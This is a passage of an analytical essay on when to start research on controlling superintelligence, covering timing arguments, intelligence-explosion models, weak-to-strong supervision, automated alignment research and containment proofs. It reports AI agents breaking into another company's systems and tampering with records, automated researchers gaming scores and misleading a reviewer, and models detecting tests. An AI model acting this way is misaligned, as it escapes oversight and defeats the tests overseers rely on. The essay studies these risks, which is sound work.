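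The table gives values for *p*, the extra chance of being unprepared, in the test for a pressing problem, *q* × *p* × *H* > *S*. For a delay of five years, *p* is about 13 percentage points with the shortest median, 10 with the middle one and 3 with the longest. For someone who expects superintelligence in a century and thinks the chance *q* that it is dangerous is only one in ten, *q* × *p* is still about 0.3 per cent. If *H* is the death of everyone alive, the expected loss is around 25 million lives, which is very large compared with the value of five years of other work by a small field. This calculation assumes that the research would succeed on schedule.

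The delay matters only if superintelligence arrives between 10 and 15 years from now. Control would be late for any earlier arrival and ready for any later one, with or without the delay. So *p* is the probability of arrival in those five years, and the median is only a rough guide to it.

Ng would presumably reject the assumption of a constant yearly chance, because it allows superintelligence to arrive as early as next year. If he could be sure that nothing would happen for fifty years, *p* would be zero, and people could put off the work for forty years without losing anything. But he would need to be very sure, because someone who thinks superintelligence is probably centuries away, but gives a 10 per cent chance that it arrives in those five years, has the same *p* as someone with a median of 24 years.

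The ten-year lead time is a guess, and nobody has a good estimate to replace it. Dafoe and Russell noted in 2016 that Wiener had stated the problem in 1960 and that it was still unsolved. In 2026, Pistillo and colleagues quoted leading AI companies as admitting that no laboratory had sufficiently solved alignment. The lack of a solution is some evidence that the problem is hard, but hardly anyone worked on it for most of those 66 years.

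A longer lead time makes control more likely to come too late but, in this example, reduces the effect of delay. With a median of 16 years and a lead time of 20, the probability that control comes too late is 58 per cent if work starts now and 66 per cent if it starts in five years. The delay adds 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the shorter lead time, because control would be late in more of the cases even without the delay.

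### Which early work pays

The example also assumes that a year of research now achieves as much as a year of research later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that earlier research often achieves much less, a problem he called nearsightedness. A researcher might spend a decade on one way of making self-improving AI safe, then find that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation mattered more, or that the industry would have done the work anyway. Later researchers might also have better tools for the same job. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have if done later.

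In this example, early research reduces the risk much less if it transfers poorly. If each of the next five years' work is worth only a fraction *f* of a later year's, a project that starts now will be ready in 15 − 5*f* years. With a median of 16 years and *f* at one half, the probability that control comes too late is 42 per cent, about halfway between the 35 per cent for full transfer and the 48 per cent for starting in five years. If *f* is one tenth, the probability is 47 per cent, so five years of early research reduce the risk by only about one percentage point. With the same *f* and a median of 100 years, they reduce it by about a third of a point.

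But some work is more valuable the sooner people do it. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more wasted effort than a late one. Training people, recruiting them and making organisations work better all bring benefits for longer if they happen early. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of work later. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for this kind of work because trained people and money can move to whatever turns out to matter.

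Ord was least sure about what he calls serial depth, the extent to which research has to proceed in stages, as builders can't start on the second storey of a skyscraper until the first is standing. Where research does have to proceed this way, hiring ten times as many researchers in the final year would not make up for a late start. He couldn't tell how many years ahead such research has to begin, since the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. He also allowed for some specific research early on, if it helped to show whether the risk was credible or brought more people into the field.

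Because surveys at the time put roughly human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, Ord recommended a decade of mostly preparatory work, with more research on specific risks in the decades after that. That first decade ended in 2024, so even on his timetable researchers should now be moving towards direct work on control. Most forecasts of human-level AI have also moved earlier since he wrote.

Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do more direct research on AI safety even then. If human-level AI arrives late, many other people will have worked on its safety by that time. If it arrives early, only the people already working on it can have helped. Assuming each additional year of work adds less than the one before, an extra year makes more difference in the early case.

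He expects such diminishing returns because nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten. The chance of solving it should then grow roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 raises the chance by as much as going from 100 to 1,000. An extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much if the total will be 100 as if it will be 1,000.

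Cotton-Barratt's first model compares the value *v* of work aimed at AI that comes soon, within 20 years, with that of work aimed at AI that comes 20 to 70 years later:

*v*(soon)/*v*(later) = *p*(soon)/*p*(later) × *n*(soon)/*n*(later) × *r*(later)/*r*(soon).

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work that people will have done in time. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. These researchers thought AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later, but by their estimates work aimed at the early case was still about three times as valuable.

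In his second model, work attracts more work, so an early contribution keeps growing until people need the solution. The ratio is then only about 0.66, which makes work aimed at the later case about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at the earlier one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

These figures came from five to eight people who disagreed widely. For the first model, multiplying all the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. That range is too wide to support a precise split of effort, but the reasoning about who will be able to help in the early case doesn't depend on this calculation.

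That reasoning also corrects the ten-year example, which assumes that nothing people do now can help if superintelligence arrives within ten years. If control turns out to be easier than expected, or if half-finished methods are of some use, today's work matters most when superintelligence arrives early. As Cotton-Barratt points out, if early AI has a 1 per cent chance, work to prepare for it will look pointless in nearly all of the other 99 per cent of cases, even if it was the right decision.

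### Whether a warning would come in time

People could avoid a lot of misdirected work by waiting for a clear sign that superintelligence is near. Waiting would be safe if the sign left enough time to develop control methods. If those methods take ten years to develop and the sign comes three years ahead, people will be unprepared for the first seven years of superintelligence.

There are reasons to expect some warning. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, expects AI systems to fail in lesser ways before they fail catastrophically, and people to learn from those failures. His example is research on fairness, which grew quickly after someone noticed that AI systems were not very fair. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare waiting for such failures to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire, though Shah expects the first failures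 to be less serious than that.

In at least one incident, in July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing acted outside their assigned task and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. An incident like this can prompt more work on control, but it doesn't show how many years are left to do that work.

It is also hard to decide in advance which sign should prompt work to start, because AI improves gradually and people get used to each step. Someone who promised in 2015 to take the problem seriously once AI systems wrote most of the code at a leading AI company would have had to start by May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were by then writing over 80 per cent of the approved code at Anthropic, up from a few per cent in January 2025.

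### AI doing AI research

An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by doing the research themselves, would shorten any warning. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this research AI already does. Its model Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the company's new code by November 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The share of research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. About 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led.

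Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why these shares can differ from the resulting gains in speed. If AI does a share *a* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job gets done 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. A share of 26 per cent makes it only 1.35 times as fast, 50 per cent twice as fast, 90 per cent ten times and 99 per cent a hundred times. Real AI systems take time over their share and also help people with the rest, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest that most of the acceleration would come late, after years in which automation rose steadily and progress sped up only modestly.

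Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, examine whether better software alone could produce an intelligence explosion. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost the same to run as today's systems, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. But each added researcher contributes less as the easy discoveries run out. Once AI has taken over all the research, the pace of progress depends on *r*, the return to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1.

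Estimates from past AI progress put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Chan and colleagues warn that the data are limited. Other constraints might well slow research. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that companies would run short of computing power and the explosion wouldn't happen. A single training run can also take three months or more, however capable the researchers are.

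The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances, and that bottlenecks are likely to hold back the rapid, sustained growth that an intelligence explosion requires. The history of industries from agriculture to semiconductors supports him, since steady progress in them has required ever more research (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

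AI differs from those industries because the product can do the research. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power when

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms directly speeds up the discovery of further gains. Each 1 per cent gain in efficiency also makes AI *c* per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by *b* per cent. In other industries only *a* matters, and it is well below 1. If *a* were 0.4 for AI, the acceleration would sustain itself once *b* × *c* exceeded 0.6.

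Using data from AI companies, they calculate that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been roughly 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. This suggests that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, although the gain seems to be rising. This is compatible with the higher estimates of *r*, because those describe a future in which AI does all the research.

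It might not be obvious when AI self-improvement starts to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is above 1 when improvements in one generation of AI lead to larger improvements in the next. If the number were 1.1, for example, an initial gain would have grown by only about 60 per cent after five generations, and many people would take that for ordinary progress. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, for other reasons such as a burst of spending. So anyone who waited for a visible acceleration could start work too late, or could mistake the effect of spending for compounding self-improvement.

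Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the most extreme growth is harder to achieve than recent models imply. For AI capability to approach infinity by a particular date, even in theory, the time between generations would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. He expects any period of very fast growth to end when developers can't shorten that time further. He adds that many of the models describe AI that gets cheaper to run rather than more intelligent.

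Slower growth than that could still leave too little time. If each new generation took three months and was twice as efficient as the last, AI would become sixteen times as efficient in a year, and forty generations would pass during ten years of research on control. Ord worries that large jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power, which Shah expects to provide the warnings.

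AI could speed up research on control as well. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one research problem in AI safety. If AI made every part of the work ten times as fast, a lead time of ten years would shrink to one, which would be a strong reason to leave much of the work until later. But laws, inspections and physical safeguards would be much harder to speed up, and Chan and colleagues expect some to take years to set up. People would also have to check that the AI's solutions worked, and at present they check very little. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which its staff read about 50.

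### Whether people can expect a solution

Agar accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence but sees no reason to slow AI down. He compares the problem to the range of electric cars. Suppose nobody in 2016 could make a battery that would power a car for more than 600 kilometres. People could still expect one, because designers only had to go on doing what they were already doing. They would have no such reason to expect time travel to bring back a live *Tyrannosaurus*, because no existing technology is leading towards it. Agar thinks the solution to control will, like the battery, come from continued progress in the field, so delaying AI would also delay the solution.

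Agar's main reason is that machines will learn to act in the world gradually. The first ones will be "clumsy agents", which may know a great deal but are bad at making and carrying out plans. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. A clumsy agent with a bad goal would reveal it. If a machine that studied the causes of cancer decided to give people cancer, it might start advising them to smoke and use sunbeds, and its programmers would notice and correct it. Agar expects plenty of such "do overs" before any machine is competent enough to be really dangerous. He also expects different AI systems to restrain one another, as people in a community restrain its dangerous members.

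Even if Agar is right, people shouldn't put off research on control. Batteries improved because many engineers worked on them, and nobody could have expected better ones if those engineers had all waited. Agar argues against delaying AI, and he thinks it is good that some people worry about superintelligence, although he likens this to worrying about an alien invasion. The "moral education" he wants programmers to give clumsy machines is itself work on control.

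The battery comparison also leaves out the order of events. A five-year delay in getting a better battery is an inconvenience, but a method of control that comes five years after the first superintelligence may be useless. Trends in AI would have to produce control before superintelligence, and the only reason Agar gives to expect that order is the many chances to correct mistakes.

Those opportunities are real, but they help only with mistakes that people notice and can undo. A single error that nobody can undo might be enough for a catastrophe, even if a company fixes a thousand others. If each new generation of AI had a 1 per cent chance of containing such an error, the chance that at least one of forty generations contained one would be 33 per cent. The risk per generation could be much lower, especially while the systems are clumsy. But it would probably rise as they became more capable,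 because a capable system could have reasons to resist correction and more ability to do so.

The Hugging Face incident partly supports Agar. The agents' behaviour was discovered, OpenAI still had control of its own computers, and the company could change its training and testing afterwards. But Chan and colleagues report that the agents tried to tamper with their own records, which suggests that misbehaviour by future systems might be harder to detect. The agents also cooperated with one another, although OpenAI had set them to work separately. They all came from the same company, so the incident provides little evidence about whether systems from rival companies would restrain one another.

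There is stronger evidence that bad goals can escape notice. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish normal AI models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. They also say models are getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response. Agar's programmers would have no reason to correct a machine that passed every test.

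If AI develops gradually, as Agar expects, the best time to learn how to detect and correct bad goals is while agents are still clumsy and their mistakes do little harm. Part of that period has already passed, since today's agents can plan and carry out far more than Watson could.

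## Whether control can be studied before superintelligence exists

Premise 5 is that researchers can do useful work on control now. A long lead time is no reason to start early if early work can't help. Ng doubted that it could, and Yann LeCun has made the same objection more forcefully.

### Making a machine safe before anyone has designed it

Engineers make machines safe by learning how they fail. Someone who worried about air travel in 1850 couldn't have discovered that metal wings crack after thousands of flights, because nobody had built one or knew that aircraft would have them. He might have spent his career making balloons safer. People who study the control of superintelligence today may be in the same position. They have neither a design to examine nor a system to test, so a wrong theory of control could go undetected for decades.

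LeCun made this objection in May 2024, after Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment at OpenAI and called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun replied that researchers first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". He expects people to make AI safe by improving one model after another, as they did with cars and airliners.

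The recent history of AI gives him some support. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, LeCun, Russell and Yoshua Bengio debated in 2019 whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. At the time, leading systems learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody was sure how to teach such a system what people care about. Then companies began training language models on vast amounts of human writing, and the models picked up a fair understanding of human values. Anyone who had spent the previous years trying to teach values to game-playing agents might have found that much of the work no longer applied.

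LeCun's remark about the cat has held up less well. He credited cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and an ability to plan. He didn't think size alone explained what AI lacked, and in an interview quoted in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he estimated that a cat's brain has about 1.6 trillion connections, roughly as many as the largest language models had adjustable numbers. AI agents now sometimes finish week-long software tasks, which take a good deal of reasoning and planning. They also keep notes in files from one session to the next, a crude form of persistent memory.

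Success at software is little evidence of ability in the physical world, so that part of LeCun's comparison may still hold. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that in 2025 he advised researchers not to work on language models and to build systems that are safe by design instead of relying on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

If LeCun is right that language models will never reach human level, superintelligence needs a new design and will probably take longer to arrive. If he is wrong, it could arrive fairly soon and will closely resemble today's systems. Research on present systems is therefore most likely to be relevant if superintelligence comes early, when there is least time to do the research. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford also judged current work more relevant to early AI than to late AI. But present research might be of little use if a new design arrived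 suddenly and soon.

Some of the difficulty also doesn't depend on a system's design, because any system smarter than its supervisors will produce work they can't fully judge. OpenAI set up a team to study this problem.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team that July, under Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and admitted that it had no way to control it. Its main alignment method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of a model's answers, the company trains a second model to predict their choices, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly.

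The method works only if people can tell which answer is better. A superhuman system might write a million lines of code that nobody can check for hidden dangers. In an interview with Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said that such a system might learn to avoid only the mistakes people would find, rather than all mistakes. During training, both behaviours would look the same.

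OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and run it on huge amounts of computing power to work out how to align superintelligence. To train it, the team would need scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI work they couldn't judge unaided. For example, one AI system could look for bugs in another's code. People would still have to check whether each suspected bug was real, but that is much easier than finding all the bugs themselves. The team also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check that its tests caught them.

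Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, raised a difficulty with using AI to solve alignment. Such an AI has to be clever and creative, and has to understand how AI systems go wrong. If people can already make it trustworthy, it isn't clear what problem remains for it to solve. The same difficulty applies to Good's docile ultraintelligent machine.

Leike answered that the automated researcher could work on small, separate tasks, such as suggesting a follow-up experiment to a paper, and wouldn't need long-term goals. It could also be less capable than the best AI available, because it wouldn't have to compete with other companies' products. Its first task would be to align a slightly better version of itself, which would then align the next one. Leike accepted that people alive today might never be able to align a superintelligence directly, but he thought aligning the next generation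 of models was a substantially easier problem.

An AI that could do alignment research could also do research on making AI more capable. Leike thought alignment would gain more from this because its research community was much smaller. Whether it does depends on how companies divide the AI researchers between the two fields. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities. If each group gets 1,000 AI researchers of equal ability, alignment goes from a tenth of the size of capabilities research to just over half, but if each group gets ten per person, it stays at a tenth.

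OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the work over four years, and aimed to solve the main technical problems by mid-2027. Leike told Wiblin the deadline was ambitious but possible to meet. He was also confident that he could get more computing power if he had a good plan for using it.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the remaining group of about 25 people and reassigned them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company described this as integrating the work more deeply with its other research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

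Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team who said that it never got close to the promised share and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of them said the pledge was vague enough to mean 20 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

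The team's end is poor evidence for LeCun's objection, because its members still had experiments to do. Kahn's sources said that a shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and many members continued this kind of work elsewhere. But the episode shows that a company may consider control urgent in principle and still use its computing power for something else.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

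Because there was no superintelligence to test, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023) used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superintelligence. If a weak model can bring out the full abilities of a stronger one, perhaps people can do the same with machines smarter than themselves.

The researchers first trained a small model on a task using the correct answers. In the most extreme comparisons, this model was about as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It then labelled new examples, getting some of them wrong. Next, a much stronger model, as capable as GPT-4 in some cases, learned the task from these flawed labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the strong model on the correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision.

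They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*student* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*).

Here *weak* is the small model's score, *student* is the score of the strong model trained on the small model's labels, and *ceiling* is the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. If the three scores are 60, 75 and 90 per cent, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 when *student* equals *weak* and 1 when *student* equals *ceiling*.

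In nearly every case the student outperformed its supervisor, despite learning only from the supervisor's labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model had already learned a lot about the task in its earlier training, so the labels only had to specify which task to do. The supervisor's errors also seem hard to copy. Larger students agreed with them less often than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded agreement.

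How much of the gap they recovered depended on the task.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of the best added method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with GPT-4 and a GPT-2-level supervisor |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the gap was small | Clear improvement, mostly for larger students |
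| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points higher |

For the language questions, the added method rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. For chess, Burns and colleagues used a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one. This resembles Leike's plan for each generation to align its successor, and it worked better than having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. But it helped only a little with the language questions and not at all with predicting preferences, so small steps are not always safer than large ones.

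The poor result on preferences matters most, because companies use this task to align their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback would probably work badly on superhuman models without further research.

They also explained why even the good results may mislead. A superintelligence will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily learn to copy human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no particular practice in imitating a small model. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, so the knowledge was relatively easy to bring out. A superhuman ability might come from training without human examples and be harder to bring out. In a small test of this second worry, an old image-recognition program supervised a stronger one that had never seen any labels, and the stronger program still did much better than its supervisor.

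The student in these experiments also had no reason to mislead its supervisor. The experiments tested whether a capable model would use what it knew, so they can't show how to supervise a system that understands what people want but has other goals. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that its methods might stop working if models learned to detect and undermine supervision.

Later theoretical work supports some of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend heavily on the supervisor. The supervisor has to perform well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80 per cent confident, it is right about 80 per cent of the time. Too much training on the weak labels also does harm, because the student starts to copy the supervisor's errors. This suggests that with human supervisors,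 it is important to know which judgements they are unsure of.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

By 2026 researchers could test a modest version of the automated alignment researcher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the weak-to-strong problem. Each copy could run experiments, share results with the others and submit its ideas to a server that returned a PGR score. The supervisor and student were small, publicly available models with about half a billion and four billion parameters, respectively.

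Two human researchers first spent seven days refining four of the most promising published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude then worked for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The copies worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. So the result is stronger evidence of how cheaply AI can try many ideas than of how good each idea was.

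The best method did well on mathematics (0.94) and less well on coding (0.47), neither of which Claude had worked on. The second-best also helped with mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so a better trial might have a different result. But it also found that the automated researchers tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

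They also cheated. One of them noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor and had the student choose that answer. Another ran pieces of code to find out whether they worked, although the task was to predict this without running them. Anthropic caught and disqualified both.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who worked on the 2023 experiment and left OpenAI in 2024 (Fortune, 2024), took part in a broader study at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 one known failure at a time. The ten failures included deception, flattering agreement with the user and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each copy read earlier research, devised a way to train the behaviour out of a small model, and had about half an hour on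 one chip to run the training.

For each failure, three to five tests measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (*score* − *baseline*) / (*optimum* − *baseline*).

Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. With four tests, a method that closed half the distance on three and none of it on the fourth would score 0, while an ordinary average would give it 37.5 per cent. Scoring this way made it harder for a method to succeed by doing well on only one kind of test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

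For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a further test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for more testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly reduced the bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations. But the improvement was often far from complete. In comparisons on flattery, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

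Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the ten failures. The AI teams overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI teams' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks scored above zero, so any positive score was enough to beat them. The study therefore doesn't show that Claude is a better alignment researcher than an experienced person with the same opportunities.

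The part closest to Leike's narrower aim used one model to align a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples used, the early version reached 65 per cent on a combined measure of the ten failures. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training reached 72 per cent. The result is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and it was scored on the same measure that Sonnet had been trying to improve. The two-point gap between the models is also very small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

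### What known failures reveal about unknown ones

Both studies gave the AI researchers a score to improve. Anthropic could calculate the PGR because it had the correct answers, and Chen and colleagues could measure deception because other researchers had already written tests for it. Nobody has the correct answers to questions that only a superintelligence can answer, or a test for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

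Progress on known failures might still help with unknown ones. If a model learns not to deceive people in five very different situations, it may also be more honest in a sixth. Chen and colleagues found that variety was important for this kind of carryover. When the AI researchers tried to improve results on only one test, the benefit didn't extend to others.

But a new test of deception still measures only deception. Fixing one failure can also make another worse, so when Sonnet trained Opus, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten failures on their list. They could not have rejected a method for worsening a failure that wasn't on the list.

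Training against a test can also make the test less informative. Suppose that half of all models have a hidden bad goal, that models without one always pass a certain test, and that models with one pass it 10 per cent of the time. A model that passes is then 91 per cent likely to have no bad goal. Now suppose that developers train their models to pass, and that this leaves the bad goals in place but 90 per cent of the models that have one now pass. A model that passes is then only 53 per cent likely to have no bad goal, even though many more models pass. Leike therefore wanted to keep the tests used in training completely separate from those used to check whether the training had worked.

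Checking the work is harder when the researcher is an AI. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods they reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their AI researchers weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring itself. They also cite a 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which argues that automated research is most dangerous on questions where human judgement is unreliable, because people could accept its mistakes without noticing.

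Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. In the main study, the AI researchers could try about 150 methods on each failure because testing a method took half an hour of training. If each method took five days to test, five AI researchers working in parallel would need 150 days to try as many. Research on making AI more capable often gets quicker feedback, so it could move further ahead of research on control.

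Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of AI models will have, using the history of earlier generations. Researchers could start now and check the predictions whenever a company released a new model. The predictions would be less reliable for failures that appear only above human level, since earlier generations would have shown no sign of them.

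### Whether alignment is proving easy

Some researchers think ordinary AI development is already solving the problem. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on alignment. The following month, David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment made no further progress.

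There are good reasons to be more optimistic than people were ten years ago. Language models understand human values much better than many researchers expected. AI has also improved gradually, as Agar expected, so developers have had chances to correct their mistakes. Garriga-Alonso argues that this will continue, because new models cost a great deal and improve slowly during training. If so, no single model is likely to get so far ahead of the others that people couldn't recover from its first serious failure.

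Even some people who disagree with him accept much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike, who now leads alignment research there, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had not been sure that models would stay aligned when trained with much more reinforcement learning, and some early models trained this way were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on tests of its code, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot.

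Their main reply is that people can still judge most of what current systems do. Leike says researchers are working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, found that simple forms of scalable oversight worked better than he had expected, but he thinks many methods will start to fail once models are far above human level. Leike and Hubinger are paid to work on alignment, which gives them some reason to think the work is unfinished, but their employer would benefit if its models were already safe enough to sell without more work.

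This reply seems right about the limits of the evidence. Garriga-Alonso's argument, like Agar's, covers only failures that people notice. Developers have had plenty of visible failures to learn from in current AI systems, including the incidents of 2026. They would see far fewer from a superintelligence that hid its mistakes or made subtle errors in work nobody could check. Scalable oversight might solve this by having trusted AI systems check stronger ones, but people would first need good reasons to trust the checkers.

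Dalrymple's estimate is also compatible with doing more research. It assumes no further progress on alignment, so such progress could lower his estimate of extinction risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. Removing even one of those points would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today. Greenblatt similarly thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and much more safety work could reduce it to about 7 per cent.

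Before superintelligence exists, researchers can learn more about whether human judgement is enough to control it. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. Adults could then check how far the models had learned to do the task properly rather than to satisfy the children.

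## Whether control is possible, and the case for slowing development instead

Research on control is worth doing only if control is possible, and several computer scientists claim to have proved that it isn't. If they are right, the danger is a reason not to build superintelligence rather than to study how to control it. The same may be true if control is possible but the methods for it won't be ready in time.

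### A proof from the halting problem

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then loops for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts a loop. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no checker can be right about all programs.

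Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, build on this result. They call a machine containable if some method stops it from acting whenever its action would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a method needs a second kind of checker, which says whether a program will do harm. Suppose that checker existed. Take any program *T* with any input, and write a new program with two steps:

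1. Run *T* on its input.
2. Harm people.

*T* runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so the new program does harm only if *T* stops. The checker's result for the new program would therefore show whether *T* stops. No checker can determine this for every *T*, so no checker can detect harm in every program.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input and that at least one of its possible actions is harmful. The result then covers even a single fixed machine, because its input could include any program.

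But their definition of containment requires a controller to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocked every action it couldn't prove harmless would meet the first requirement and fail only the second, because it would also block some harmless actions. People might be happy with such a controller if it allowed enough useful work.

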